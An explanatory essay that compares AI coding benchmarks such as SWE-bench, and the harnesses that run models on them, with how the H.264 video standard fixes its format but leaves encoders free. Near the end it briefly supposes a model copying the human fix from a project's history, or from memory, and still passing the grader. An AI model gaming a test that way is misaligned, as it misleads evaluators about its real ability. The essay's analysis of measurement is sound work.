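# Specification and implementation in AI benchmarks: does a score measure the model or the harness?

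## What a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open

A benchmark for AI models is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of problems that a model gets right. That score depends on more than the model, although people tend to read it as a property of the model alone. A language model only takes in text and produces text, so somebody has to write its instructions, run the commands it produces, choose how much of the record to send back to it and decide when to stop it. Most benchmarks leave those jobs to whoever runs the test (the runner), much as the H.264 video standard fixes the compressed format and its decoding but leaves the encoder free.

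*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 real repair tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, with the project's code as it stood before anyone addressed it. The model has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, which is then tested to see whether it works. AI developers mostly quote scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers checked by hand. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that subset increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its material in training, but its tasks are still a good illustration of what a benchmark fixes and what it leaves open.

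### One repair from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the complete record of one SWE-bench task. The sequence of steps is still current, although the model, GPT-4 Turbo, is long out of date.

The task concerns Requests, a Python library for talking to web servers. A user reports that under Python 3.4 the line `method = builtin_str(method)` turns the byte string `b'GET'` into the text `"b'GET'"`, making the prefix and quotation marks part of the word. The server doesn't recognise this method and returns 404 Not Found. Jimenez and colleagues specified both the task text and the snapshot of the code the model starts from. The text consists of the issue's title and description, plus any comments older than the first commit of the human repair. They excluded later comments because those could reveal the answer. Each task record also has a field of hints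 from the discussion around the human repair, which Jimenez and colleagues left out of their own experiments. Anyone who gave the model those hints would be running an easier test under the same name.

The model always receives the issue with added instructions, which the benchmark does not supply. In SWE-agent, it first gets a system prompt that is the same for every task. This prompt describes a command line with some special commands, documents each of them, and requires exactly one comment and one command per reply. Another message presents the issue along with advice, beginning with the tip to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. Yang and colleagues wrote these tips by hand after reading failed attempts on practice tasks. Others who run the benchmark write different instructions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a fairly simple prompt that includes a warning to leave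 the tests alone, because a model that tidies up the code and renames a method may have the right idea and still fail.

The model's first command searched for a file called `sessions.py`, and the software around the model ran the search and returned two paths. The model opened the likelier one and got the first 100 of its 671 lines, the window size Yang and colleagues had chosen. The faulty line was not among them, so the model searched within the file, found the line at 428, jumped there and replaced it with a few lines that decode a byte string before converting it. SWE-agent checks the syntax of every such edit to a Python file and would have rejected a broken one with an error message. The model then created a small script that sends a request with `b'GET'`, ran it, got status code 200 (success), deleted the script and submitted. It used ten commands in all.

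Most of those commands exist only because the runner supplied them. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page describes a later, much smaller program from the same group that gives the model only one tool, the bash shell. A model there would have to print and edit `sessions.py` with general-purpose shell commands, and nothing would check the file's syntax unless the model ran a check itself.

The runner also controls the model's memory. A language model retains no history between calls, so the runner resends the history at every step and can alter it. SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and replaces each older one with a single line stating how many lines were omitted. Under that rule, the output from the model's first look at `sessions.py` had shrunk to one line by the tenth command. If a search finds more than 50 matches, SWE-agent withholds them all and suggests a narrower query. Mini-SWE-agent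 trims nothing between steps and appends each new message to the history.

This session ended because the model issued the `submit` command. SWE-agent also ended a session after three malformed replies in a row, and once a task had cost more than $4, it submitted whatever edits existed. The $4 limit reflected the research group's budget and isn't part of the benchmark. Epoch AI instead limits tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It allows 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads, and tells the model after each turn how much is left.

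The benchmark supplies the grader, the program that marks the model's patch right or wrong. The grader restores the original code, installs it, adds tests that the model has not seen, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the grader tries to repair the file's formatting and applies it again. Tests on the fail-to-pass list failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. Tests on the pass-to-pass list passed both before and after the repair, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. The grader gives no partial credit. Every test on both lists must pass, and a missing result counts as a failure.

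The Requests patch passed, although it differed from the human programmer's solution, which called a conversion function already in the library. Yang and colleagues note that the model's version could be harder to maintain, but this did not affect its score.

### Who decides what

A runner can slightly change even the parts that the benchmark fixes. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and it uses an amended test list for one of the remaining 484. To prevent cheating, it also cuts the test machine off from the network and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human repair. In the Requests task, the model's check script contacted a public website. On Epoch AI's machines, that script would have failed however good the repair was, and the model would have needed another way to test its work.

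Another choice, the temperature setting, isn't visible in the session. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Yang and colleagues tried several combinations of temperature, window size and history length on 37 practice tasks, then used temperature 0, which always picks the most likely token.

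The table compares the Requests session with other runners' choices. Some of those choices come from EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, the documentation for a 50-task version that copies mini-SWE-agent's set-up.

| Part | Who decides | In the Requests task | Another runner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Authors; runners sometimes drop a few | One of 2,294 | 484 of 500 (Epoch AI) |
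| Prompt | Authors for the issue text, runner for the rest | Command manual, reply format, tips | Short prompt with a warning about tests (Epoch AI) |
| Answer extraction | Authors require a patch; runner decides how to collect it | `submit` command gathers all edits | Model prints a marker line, then the patch (EvalScope) |
| Tools | Runner | File viewer, search, checked editor, shell | Bash only (PyPI) |
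| Context management | Runner | Outputs before the last five cut to one line | Nothing trimmed (PyPI) |
| Budget | Runner | $4 per task | 250 steps (EvalScope) |
| Sampling | Runner | Temperature 0 | Temperature left unset (mini-SWE-agent, version 2) |
| Machine resources | Authors for the software versions, runner for the machine | Container with internet access | No network (Epoch AI); 60 seconds per command by default (EvalScope) |
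| Grader | Authors | Both test lists must pass | Same rule |

A benchmark fixes a task format, which consists of the problems, the form an answer must take and the rule for grading it. Nearly everything else in the table belongs to the harness, the software around a model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, trims its history and decides when to stop. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness, and divides the harness into six parts that deal with observation, context, control, action, state and verification.

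Many writers say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and in discussions of benchmark scores the two words mean the same thing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them together as the system that enables a model to act as an agent. The overlap has caused enough confusion that Hugging Face published a glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

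An evaluation library is different from a harness. It puts fixed questions to a model and scores the replies, and it can do so without giving the model tools or a second turn. The best-known example is EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, which is a library despite its name. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 multiple-choice questions, a library needs little more than a template to put around each question and its four options. Even so, when Epoch AI compared four libraries in a newsletter post on benchmarking, it found four different templates and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. An evaluation library can also include a harness, as EvalScope does for its SWE-bench tasks.

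### The question in symbols

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H on a given benchmark. They argue that changing the harness alone can move a model above or below a competitor, but a leaderboard that lists only model names and scores omits H.

Chance comes in as well. One pass of a model in a harness over all the tasks is a run. A rerun repeats it with nothing changed and will often give a slightly different number, so a published score is B(M, H) plus some luck, e. Suppose one developer publishes a score S₁ for model M₁ in harness H₁, and another publishes S₂ for M₂ in H₂. Then

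S₁ − S₂ = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)] + (e₁ − e₂)

The first bracket changes the model while keeping harness H₁. The second is a harness swap, a comparison that changes only the harness and keeps the model and tasks the same. The remaining term is due to chance.

This division of the credit depends on the order of the exchanges. In a made-up example, M₁ scores 60% in H₁ and 50% in H₂, while M₂ scores 55% in H₁ and 57% in H₂. The published scores are 60% for M₁ in H₁ and 57% for M₂ in H₂, so M₁ leads by 3 percentage points. With both models in H₁, M₁ leads by 5 points, but with both in H₂, it trails by 7. The 12-point difference between these results is the interaction, the part that is specific to a particular pairing of model and harness. If the interaction were zero, the model's share of the lead would be the same in either harness.

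Zhang and colleagues split the variance of B across many models and harnesses into a part for the models, a part for the harnesses and a part for the interaction between them. Their equation has no separate term for chance, so if someone estimates it from single runs, the interaction term will include random variation. Two runs can also reach the same score by solving different tasks, so it helps to know the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the runs.

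Suppose one published score comes from model M₁ in harness H₁ and another from model M₂ in harness H₂. The two scores alone cannot show how much of their difference is due to the models, the harnesses, the particular pairings or chance. Separating these effects also requires testing M₁ in H₂ and M₂ in H₁, and running all four combinations more than once.

A reader who wants to rank models doesn't need the full breakdown, only a comparison of M₁ and M₂ in a common harness, one that the tester applies to every model. The SWE-bench website has a leaderboard where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, next to a full leaderboard that admits systems of any design. The common harness is still only one of many possible harnesses, and it changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to 0 where possible, while version 2 uses the models'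 built-in tool calling and leaves the temperature unset. According to the website, results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

That ranking is less useful to someone buying an agent, who wants B(M, H) and the price for the exact pair on offer. H is often a native harness, one that the model's developer builds or recommends, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard suits the buyer better, since each row lists both a scaffold and a model, and the site calculates costs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the only well-defined way to read a single agent score is as a score for the pair, because this reading does not separate M from H.

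Someone assessing danger needs to know the highest B(M, H) over all the harnesses that a capable user might build. Getting a model to show the most it can do on a test is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's framework for dangerous capabilities. A clumsy harness could have led OpenAI to rate a model below "Medium" when its abilities warranted at least that level.

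## How H.264 fixes the format, frees the encoder and tests conformance

H.264, or Advanced Video Coding, is a format for compressed video. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) developed it jointly with ISO/IEC and approved the first edition in 2003. ITU's *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (2026) lists sixteen editions, the latest from June 2026. An encoder compresses pictures into a stream of bits, called the bitstream, and a decoder turns the bitstream back into pictures. H.264 defines the bitstream and how to decode it. It leaves the design of the encoder to whoever builds it, provided that the encoder produces valid bitstreams, much as a benchmark can leave the harness to whoever runs it.

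### From picture to bitstream

A small uncompressed video of 352 by 288 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 36 million bits per second. Much of that is repetition, because each picture usually resembles the one before it and neighbouring pixels resemble each other. An H.264 encoder divides each picture into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and removes the repetition in four steps.

The encoder first predicts each block from pixels it has already coded. It can use the same picture, for example by copying the row of pixels just above a block down through the block. It can also copy an area from another picture, usually from a slightly different position. The offset is the motion vector, which H.264 records to a quarter of a pixel. The encoder can use one motion vector for a whole macroblock or split it into as many as sixteen blocks, each with its own vector. It then subtracts the prediction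 from the real pixels to get the residual.

Next, a transform rewrites each 4-by-4 block of the residual as 16 coefficients. One coefficient reflects the block's average, and the others measure increasingly fine patterns. In smooth areas, most of the coefficients are close to zero.

Quantisation divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 18 becomes 1.8 and then 2, which the decoder turns back into 20. The picture loses information in the rounding. The quantisation parameter, Q, sets the step size. It has 52 values, and the step doubles each time Q rises by 6.

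Entropy coding then writes the modes, motion vectors and rounded coefficients as bits without losing information, using short codes for common values and long codes for rare ones. H.264 offers two methods, and the more complex one typically uses 5 to 15% fewer bits than the other.

The decoder reads these values, scales the coefficients back up, inverts the transform, adds the prediction and smooths the edges between blocks. The encoder does the same reconstruction as it goes, because its next prediction must start from the picture the decoder will have, not from the original.

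### What the encoder decides alone

A motion vector in the bitstream specifies exactly which pixels the decoder must copy, but H.264 has no rule for how an encoder finds a good vector. *Performance comparison among popular implementations of H.264 encoders* (El-Arsh, Elliethy and colleagues, 2021) puts this search at 60 to 80% of an encoder's computing. The Joint Model (JM), the reference software from the team behind the standard, can try every position in a search window. A window that reaches 32 pixels in each direction has 65 × 65 = 4,225 whole-pixel positions, before any refinement to quarter pixels.

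*X264* (Merritt and Vanam, 2017) describes the shortcuts taken by the free encoder x264. (The draft dates from 2006 or soon after; 2017 is the year of the online copy.) In its more thorough fast search, x264 starts from up to ten candidate vectors, most borrowed from neighbouring blocks and the previous frame. It then tries small patterns of positions around the best candidate and stops early if nothing improves. A search that misses the best match leaves a larger residual, which means more bits or lower quality, but the decoder can follow the resulting vector just as easily.

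The encoder also has to choose a mode for each block, meaning how to split it and what to predict it from. The usual method gives every option a cost,

J = D + λR

where D is the distortion (commonly the sum of the squared differences between the original and the decoded pixels), R is the number of bits, and λ is the price of a bit in units of distortion. The encoder picks the option with the lowest J.

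In a made-up example, an encoder has two options for a block and picks the one with the lower D + λR. Option 1 predicts the block as a whole, with distortion D = 100 and R = 20 bits. Option 2 splits the block, with D = 60 and R = 35. At λ = 2 the totals are 140 and 130, so the encoder picks option 2. At λ = 4 they are 180 and 200, so it picks option 1. The choice changes at λ = 40/15, or about 2.7, because option 2 reduces distortion by 40 units and uses 15 more bits. Both options produce legal streams, and neither stream contains λ.

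Encoder designers normally set λ from Q. One common rule for H.264 is λ = 0.85 × 2^((Q − 12)/3), which doubles λ each time Q rises by three. The coarser the quantisation, the more weight the encoder then gives to saving bits.

The encoder can even choose how to round. Merritt and Vanam describe a mode of x264 that would try both 2 and 1 for the coefficient of 1.8 in the example above. Rounding to 1 adds distortion, but 1 may have a shorter code than 2, and the choice also affects the code lengths of later coefficients. The encoder keeps the result with the better balance of distortion and total code length.

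Rate control spreads the available bits over the whole clip. In two-pass mode, x264 first collects data on every frame. It then gives each frame bits in proportion to its complexity raised to the power 0.6, where complexity is the frame's predicted size at a constant Q. A frame twice as complex as another therefore gets only about 1.5 times as many bits. The encoder scales these shares to the file size the user asked for and corrects Q during encoding if its predictions are wrong. A live broadcast leaves no time for a first pass, so x264 has other modes that use only past frames.

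The standard's designers left all this open on purpose. Equipment from different manufacturers only has to interpret the bits in the same way, so a maker of encoders can trade compression against hardware cost or time to market. A phone that compresses video live and a studio preparing a disc can use very different encoders, and the same player can handle both streams if it supports the features they use, so people don't have to replace their players when encoders improve.

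Because of this freedom, H.264 does not guarantee picture quality, since even a crude encoder can conform. The format includes a mode that skips prediction and transform and sends the pixel values as they are. An encoder that used this mode for every block would achieve almost no compression, but its streams would still conform if they stayed within the format's bit rate limits.

### Why decoders have to agree exactly

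Prediction makes small decoding errors accumulate, which engineers call drift. Suppose the encoder reconstructs a pixel as 100 and a decoder gets 101 from the same bits. If the next frame copies that pixel and adds 3, the encoder has 103 and the decoder has 104. The error persists, and other errors can add to it, until the encoder codes that area without using earlier frames.

Earlier video standards had this problem because they specified the inverse transform only to within a tolerance. The ideal transform involved numbers that no practical decoder could compute exactly, so each design rounded a little differently. In an email in the sample archive of MPlayer, an open-source media player, the sender reported decoding a test stream for an older format and finding that 2.09% of the pixels differed by one from the reference pictures. The sender suspected that the stream's author had used a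 different implementation of the inverse transform.

H.264 replaced the ideal transform with an integer one. The forward transform's matrix contains only 1, −1, 2 and −2, and the decoder can compute the inverse with additions and bit shifts in 16-bit arithmetic. The standard defines each operation exactly, so correct decoders can't round differently. H.264 was the first video standard under which all decoders produce identical pictures, so testers can require an exact match, which is much stricter than allowing a tolerance.

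### Testing conformance

Conformance is agreement with a specification, established by a defined test. The tests for H.264 are in a companion standard, H.264.1, and the edition in force dates from February 2016. An encoder conforms if the bitstreams it generates conform, and a decoder conforms to a particular profile and level if it can properly decode all bitstreams within the constraints of that profile and level (ITU, 2016).

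A profile is a set of coding features, and a level limits the picture size, speed and bit rate that a decoder must handle. El-Arsh and colleagues give the example of level 4, which allows 245,760 macroblocks per second. High-definition video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 8,100 macroblocks per frame, or about 243,000 per second at 30 frames per second, which is just within the limit.

*Draft Text of H.264/AVC Conformance Specification* (Suzuki, 2004) tests a bitstream by running it through the reference decoder, a program that comes with the standard. The program must not report any error or breach of the format. According to the draft, a pass gives "only a strong presumption" that the stream conforms, because the program does not check every requirement. It does not fully check timing, for example, so a readable stream may still deliver its bits at a pace that overflows a decoder's memory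 or leaves the decoder waiting for data. Checking for that may take additional software.

To test a decoder, the tester feeds it a fixed collection of bitstreams. Each comes with a short description, a readable listing of its contents and either the correct decoded pictures or hashes of them (short fingerprints that, in practice, change if the pictures do). The decoder must output every picture in the right order, with each sample exactly equal to the reference value. If only hashes are supplied, the tester computes the same hash from the decoder's output and compares the two. A decoder can also conform on timing, which requires it to output the pictures at the specified times as well.

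Many of the test streams isolate one feature. The first in Suzuki's list uses only prediction within the same picture and switches off the filter that smooths block edges. Another also uses only this kind of prediction but leaves the filter on. A decoder that passes the first and fails the second probably has a faulty filter. To claim conformance for a profile and level, a decoder has to pass every stream listed for that combination.

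The comparison needs access to the decoded samples, which a finished product such as a television may not make available. In that case, the draft leaves the test to the manufacturer during development. The picture on the screen can't be used instead, because the display process is outside the standard and may change the picture.

The procedure probably hasn't changed much since the draft. The contents page of ITU's 2014 edition has the same headings for testing bitstreams and decoders. The collection of streams has grown with the format, but the 2016 edition predates the last six editions of H.264, including the one that added the Progressive High 10 profile in 2017.

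ITU describes the tests as non-exhaustive. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in an introduction to conformance testing that no test suite could be complete, because there are far too many possible inputs and combinations of requirements to try. An implementation can therefore pass every test and still not conform, although a single failure proves that it doesn't. Conformance is even harder to establish for an encoder, because it can produce an unlimited number of streams and the tester sees only some of them.

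H.264's conformance test for encoders does not compare the decoded pictures with the original video. The reference decoder receives only the bitstream, so an encoder that turned every film into a plain grey screen would pass. For VC-2, another video format, the BBC's conformance software has the tester make this comparison, and an encoder passes only if the decoded pictures are sufficiently similar to the input.

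### Comparing encoders

Engineers therefore measure the quality of H.264 encoders separately. They give each encoder the same source clips, decode the results and compare the decoded pictures with the originals. The standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For 8-bit video, where pixel values run from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error between original and decoded pixels. An MSE of 65 gives 30 dB, and an MSE of 6.5 gives 40 dB. In its second annual comparison of H.264 encoders, Moscow State University (MSU) used PSNR while noting that it does not generally reflect how people perceive distortion. An encoder tuned to please viewers can lose on PSNR.

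One PSNR value says little without the bit rate, since any encoder can do better with more bits. Testers encode each clip at several values of Q and draw a curve of PSNR against bit rate. To reduce two curves to one number they mostly use a method that Gisle Bjøntegaard, one of the engineers behind H.264, proposed in 2001. The tester fits a smooth curve through each encoder's points, typically four, with the bit rate on a logarithmic scale. If encoders A and B need bit rates R_A(P) and R_B(P) to reach a PSNR of P, the Bjøntegaard rate difference is

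ΔR = exp( (1/(P₂ − P₁)) ∫ [ln R_B(P) − ln R_A(P)] dP ) − 1

where the integral runs from P₁ to P₂, the range that both curves cover. A result of −10% means that B needs on average 10% fewer bits for the same PSNR. The average can hide a crossing. If B needs 10% fewer bits in the upper half of the range and 10% more in the lower half, the result is −0.5%, and the encoders look equal although a user at either end would have a clear favourite.

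The result also depends on the clips and the settings, so the committees that develop video standards publish common test conditions. These list the clips, the values of Q and the encoder configuration that everyone must use when proposing a change. Members of the H.264 team followed the same principle in 2003 when they compared the new format with three older ones. They set all four encoders to choose modes by minimising J, with the same search range and the same spacing of picture types. For video streaming, H.264 needed on average 37% fewer bits than the next best format, a version of MPEG-4, and 64% fewer than MPEG-2. If the encoders had differed in quality, nobody could have told how much of the saving was due to the format.

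Someone choosing an encoder wants to see each product at its best, just as someone buying an AI agent wants to see it in its native harness. Vatolin, Kulikov and Parshin's *Fourth Annual MSU MPEG-4 AVC/H.264 Video Codec Comparison* used settings from each encoder's own developers, decoded all the streams with one reference decoder, and limited encoding time. Without a time limit, developers could choose settings that improve compression but need more computation than any customer would accept. O'Reilly's *H.264 performance*, a textbook chapter, warns that the best possible compression can take too much computation to be practical.

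Merritt and Vanam compared x264 with version 10.2 of the JM reference encoder on 19 clips of 352 by 288 pixels, at seven values of Q from 18 to 36. Both encoders could predict from five earlier pictures, and Merritt and Vanam set the options that differed between the programs for the best PSNR. On average x264 was about 50 times faster. For the same PSNR, it needed fewer bits than JM above 38 dB and up to 5% more below that. They plotted the difference across the range rather than calculating a Bjøntegaard figure, so the crossing is visible. Merritt was x264's lead developer, which is a reason for some caution, although they also reported that x264 did worse at lower quality.

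They also varied one part of x264, its method of rounding coefficients. The most thorough method needed 5% fewer bits than simple rounding but took 31% more time. That saving is as large as x264's biggest deficit against JM in their tests, so a comparison that names only the two encoders omits a setting that can matter as much as the difference it reports.

In an earlier test, *x264 vs JM 7.5c encoding results* (Toivonen, 2004), a message to the x264 developers' mailing list, found that x264 typically needed 14% more bits than JM at the same PSNR but was hundreds of times faster. Toivonen asked readers to point out any poor choice of options. x264 was then in its first year, and later improvements probably explain part of the change between the two tests, but the JM versions and settings also differed. Two conforming encoders for the same format were thus 14% apart in one test and within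 about 5% in the other.

El-Arsh and colleagues ran a newer comparison of JM, x264, FFmpeg and Cisco's OpenH264 on 20 videos. JM had the highest PSNR at a given bit rate, which they attribute to its exhaustive motion search, and the other three were about equal. The FFmpeg and x264 results may not be independent, since FFmpeg, a general video tool, commonly calls x264 to produce H.264. On nine sample videos, with one processor core, OpenH264 encoded 44 to 246 frames per second and x264 encoded 4 to 43.

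El-Arsh and colleagues credit OpenH264's speed to processor instructions that handle many pixels at once, but this is doubtful because x264 uses such instructions too. The settings are at least as likely a cause, since x264 has presets that trade speed for compression and the paper does not state which one it used. Without the preset, readers can't tell from the speed figures which encoder is faster at equal effort.

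## Mapping the codec standard onto a benchmark, and where the mapping fails

The parts of a benchmark correspond to those of H.264 if we treat the harness as the encoder and the model's ability as the source video. The harness then determines how much of that ability shows in the answer.

| Video coding | Benchmark | Fixed or free |
|---|---|---|
| Source video | The model's ability | Given |
| Encoder | Harness | Free |
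| Bitstream | Submitted answer, such as a patch | Form fixed, content free |
| Decoder | Grader | Fixed |
| Quality at a given bit rate | Score at a given cost | Measured |

The decoder row is a slightly imprecise match. An H.264 decoder only rebuilds the picture, and a separate program computes the PSNR, whereas the SWE-bench grader does both jobs.

Zhang and colleagues draw on control theory and compare the harness to the controller in a feedback loop, which helps explain why long tasks go wrong. The codec comparison is more useful for working out what has to be the same before two results mean the same thing.

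### What the encoder mapping explains

Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in 2023, before SWE-agent existed. Its grading rule still worked for SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, because it needs only a patch. Harnesses can therefore improve for years without anyone rewriting the tasks, just as x264 improved without anyone replacing a video player.

The same freedom also permits bad harnesses. A harness that shows the model only the first 100 lines of each file and never runs a test can still return patches that apply cleanly. Most of those patches may fail the benchmark's tests, but they are valid answers, just as an encoder that barely compresses its input still produces valid streams.

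The mapping also explains why a score should be reported with the compute used to get it. An encoder can improve picture quality by using more bits, and a harness can often raise a score by using more tokens or more attempts. A tester could run each harness at several compute budgets, plot score against compute, and calculate the average difference in compute at equal scores, as Bjøntegaard's method does for bit rates. However, *The Bjøntegaard Bible* (Herglotz, Och and colleagues, 2023) notes that the points on each curve must be in monotonic order. Benchmark scores from single runs may break that order, because a score can drop at a higher budget by chance.

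### Where the encoder mapping breaks down

A decoder can be tested by comparing its pictures with reference pictures. A benchmark's grader can be partly tested in the same way. On SWE-bench, a grader is faulty if it fails the human repair or passes the unrepaired code. But there is no reference score for a new model. If a developer reports 62%, there is no correct figure to compare it with, and a harness bug that lowered the score by ten points would look just like a weaker model.

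Video testers also have the source, so they can measure exactly what the encoder lost. Nobody has a model's ability on file in the same way. One could define it as the best score that any harness can get out of the model,

A(M) = max B(M, H),

where the maximum runs over every harness H that the rules and the budget allow. Chance aside, each score is then a lower bound on A(M). Suppose a model scores 50% in one harness and 58% in another. The weaker harness loses at least 8 points, but the better one might lose nothing or 20 points, and the two scores can't settle which.

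This definition depends heavily on the rules, because without any, a harness could include the human repairs and bring every model to 100%. Even a legitimate harness can contribute something of its own. Zhang and colleagues cite WarpGrep, a search agent that added just over 2 points to models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks. An encoder can't improve on its source in this way, because PSNR counts every difference from the original as an error.

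An encoder test compares encoders on the same source video. The closest benchmark equivalent is a harness swap, which runs the same model in different harnesses. Model leaderboards rank models instead, and many also let the harness vary, which is like ranking films by picture quality while each studio picks its own encoder.

Video engineers face the leaderboard's problem when they compare formats instead of encoders. In *A Comprehensive Video Codec Comparison*, Laude, Adhisantoso and colleagues (2019) point out that a standard is a text document, so engineers can test it only through an encoder. The paper grew out of a 2018 conference session where four groups presented very different results from comparing the same formats. One group found HEVC, the successor to H.264, considerably better than the rival format AV1, while another found the opposite. The groups discussed the results and concluded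 that all the numbers were plausible. Laude and colleagues trace such disagreements to the choice of encoder, its settings, the quality measure and the test clips.

An encoder's settings can affect the bit rate more than the choice of format does. According to Laude and colleagues, an encoder's fastest preset can need 179% more bits than its most thorough one for the same quality, or nearly 2.8 times as many. HEVC saves 40 to 60% compared with its predecessor, H.264, so H.264 needs about 1.7 to 2.5 times as many bits as HEVC. In their own tests, HEVC's rank depended on the encoder. Its reference encoder, HM, did better than x265, which ranked at the bottom with x264 even on the most thorough preset. Similarly, a model's rank on a leaderboard can depend on its harness.

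Another difference is that correct decoders always produce the same pictures from the same stream, while a model at a temperature above 0 can answer the same prompt differently each time. Temperature 0 reduces this variation but doesn't always remove it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the model Qwen3 Thinking 30B at temperature 0 with twelve random seeds. With vLLM, a popular program for running models, its score on GPQA-Diamond averaged 69.28%, with a spread of ±2.56 points. With most of the other programs they tried, the score was the same for all twelve seeds.

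Finally, H.264 allows any method of finding a motion vector, and only the resulting bits and pixels count. On a benchmark, it matters how the model got its answer. A model that copies the human fix from the project's history can submit the same patch as one that worked out the bug, and the grader passes both. A session log can show this copying, but it may not show that the model remembered the fix from its training data.

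### What conformance certifies

Benchmarks have no certificate of quality, and H.264's conformance test doesn't provide one for video encoders either, since even an encoder that outputs only a grey screen can pass.

A benchmark score measures how well something works, so its fair counterpart in video is the result of an encoder comparison. Neither has a reference value to match. Encoder comparisons rely instead on everyone testing under the same conditions.

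*AOM Common Test Conditions v2.0* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2021) sets out such conditions for the Alliance for Open Media, the consortium behind AV1. Its five authors worked for Tencent, Facebook, Netflix, Vimeo and Apple, companies that might each have preferred their own test.

The agreement has to extend to small details. Bjøntegaard's original proposal did not specify how to interpolate between measurements, and Herglotz and colleagues list nine public implementations that use several methods. They found that interpolation errors average less than 0.5 points in ordinary comparisons of quality against bit rate, but can reach 5 points in other uses, including comparisons between formats. They advise against basing recommendations on differences smaller than the estimated error, and the same advice applies to leaderboards.

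For a benchmark, shared conditions would mean the same tasks, harness version, budget, sampling settings, machine resources and grader for every model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* recommends comparing models with a standardised harness such as mini-SWE-agent, because customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test.

Shared conditions can still be unfair if they suit one contestant badly. To address this risk in a contest for codecs based on machine learning, *Coding standards as anchors for the CVPR CLIC video track* (2021) proposes established formats as reference points and looks for the encoder settings that make them perform best within the contest's rules. Poor settings would have made every new codec look better than it was. Similarly, testing an old model in an outdated harness can make a new model look better than it is.

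Calling a benchmark result sound may mean that the answers were valid, that the grader was correct, or that the score is comparable with another, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence in video | Evidence on a benchmark such as SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | The reference decoder reads the stream without reporting an error | The patch applies to the original code |
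| The grader is correct | The decoder's samples equal the reference samples | Known good repairs pass and known bad ones fail |
| The score is comparable | Both encoders ran under the same test conditions | Both models ran on the same tasks with the same harness, budget and settings |

A valid answer can be wrong, since a patch that applies cleanly may fix nothing. A correct grader doesn't make scores comparable either. If one runner uses 484 tasks with a short prompt and another uses all 500 with a long list of tips, the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the models, even if the grader judges every patch correctly. Running two models under identical conditions doesn't stop the grader from rejecting good repairs.

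### Serving software as the decoder

The codec comparison fits the software that runs the model itself better. In this second mapping, the bitstream is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The decoder is the serving software, which loads the weights and computes the probability of each possible next token. Pape and colleagues counted 200 such programs and services in January 2026.

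If the weights are public, several of the earlier objections no longer apply. The weights and input text determine the token probabilities before any random choice is made, so a trusted implementation can supply reference values for them. The tester also needs a set of prompts, because a bitstream decodes to one film but a model's output depends on the prompt.

The main obstacle to an exact match is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and even the batch size, which is the number of requests processed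 together.

This rounding is mostly deterministic. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) repeated computations with the same GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different GPUs of the same type. The exceptions were certain routines for models with weights compressed to integers, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program for CPUs that reproduces the GPU arithmetic bit for bit, and checked it on a full pass through the model Qwen3 4B.

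An exact test is possible only for a stated configuration, because two GPU models can produce slightly different numbers and no standard defines which is right. In this respect, AI serving is closer to the video formats that came before H.264. Software can force the same order of addition at every batch size, but this may slow serving down. Cankaya cites one set of routines that reduced throughput by about 20% and a newer set from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reports minimal overhead.

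Cankaya's result also seems hard to reconcile with the spread that Pape and colleagues found in vLLM at temperature 0, because they fixed the hardware, the software version and a batch size of one. Prefix caching may explain the spread, since it reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt and can change the order in which numbers are added. Cankaya also compared probabilities on identical tokens, so the test would miss any randomness in how a program chooses between tokens. Pape and colleagues found an example in another program, LMDeploy, which picks arbitrarily when two tokens tie for first place. The reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, always picks the token with the lower ID.

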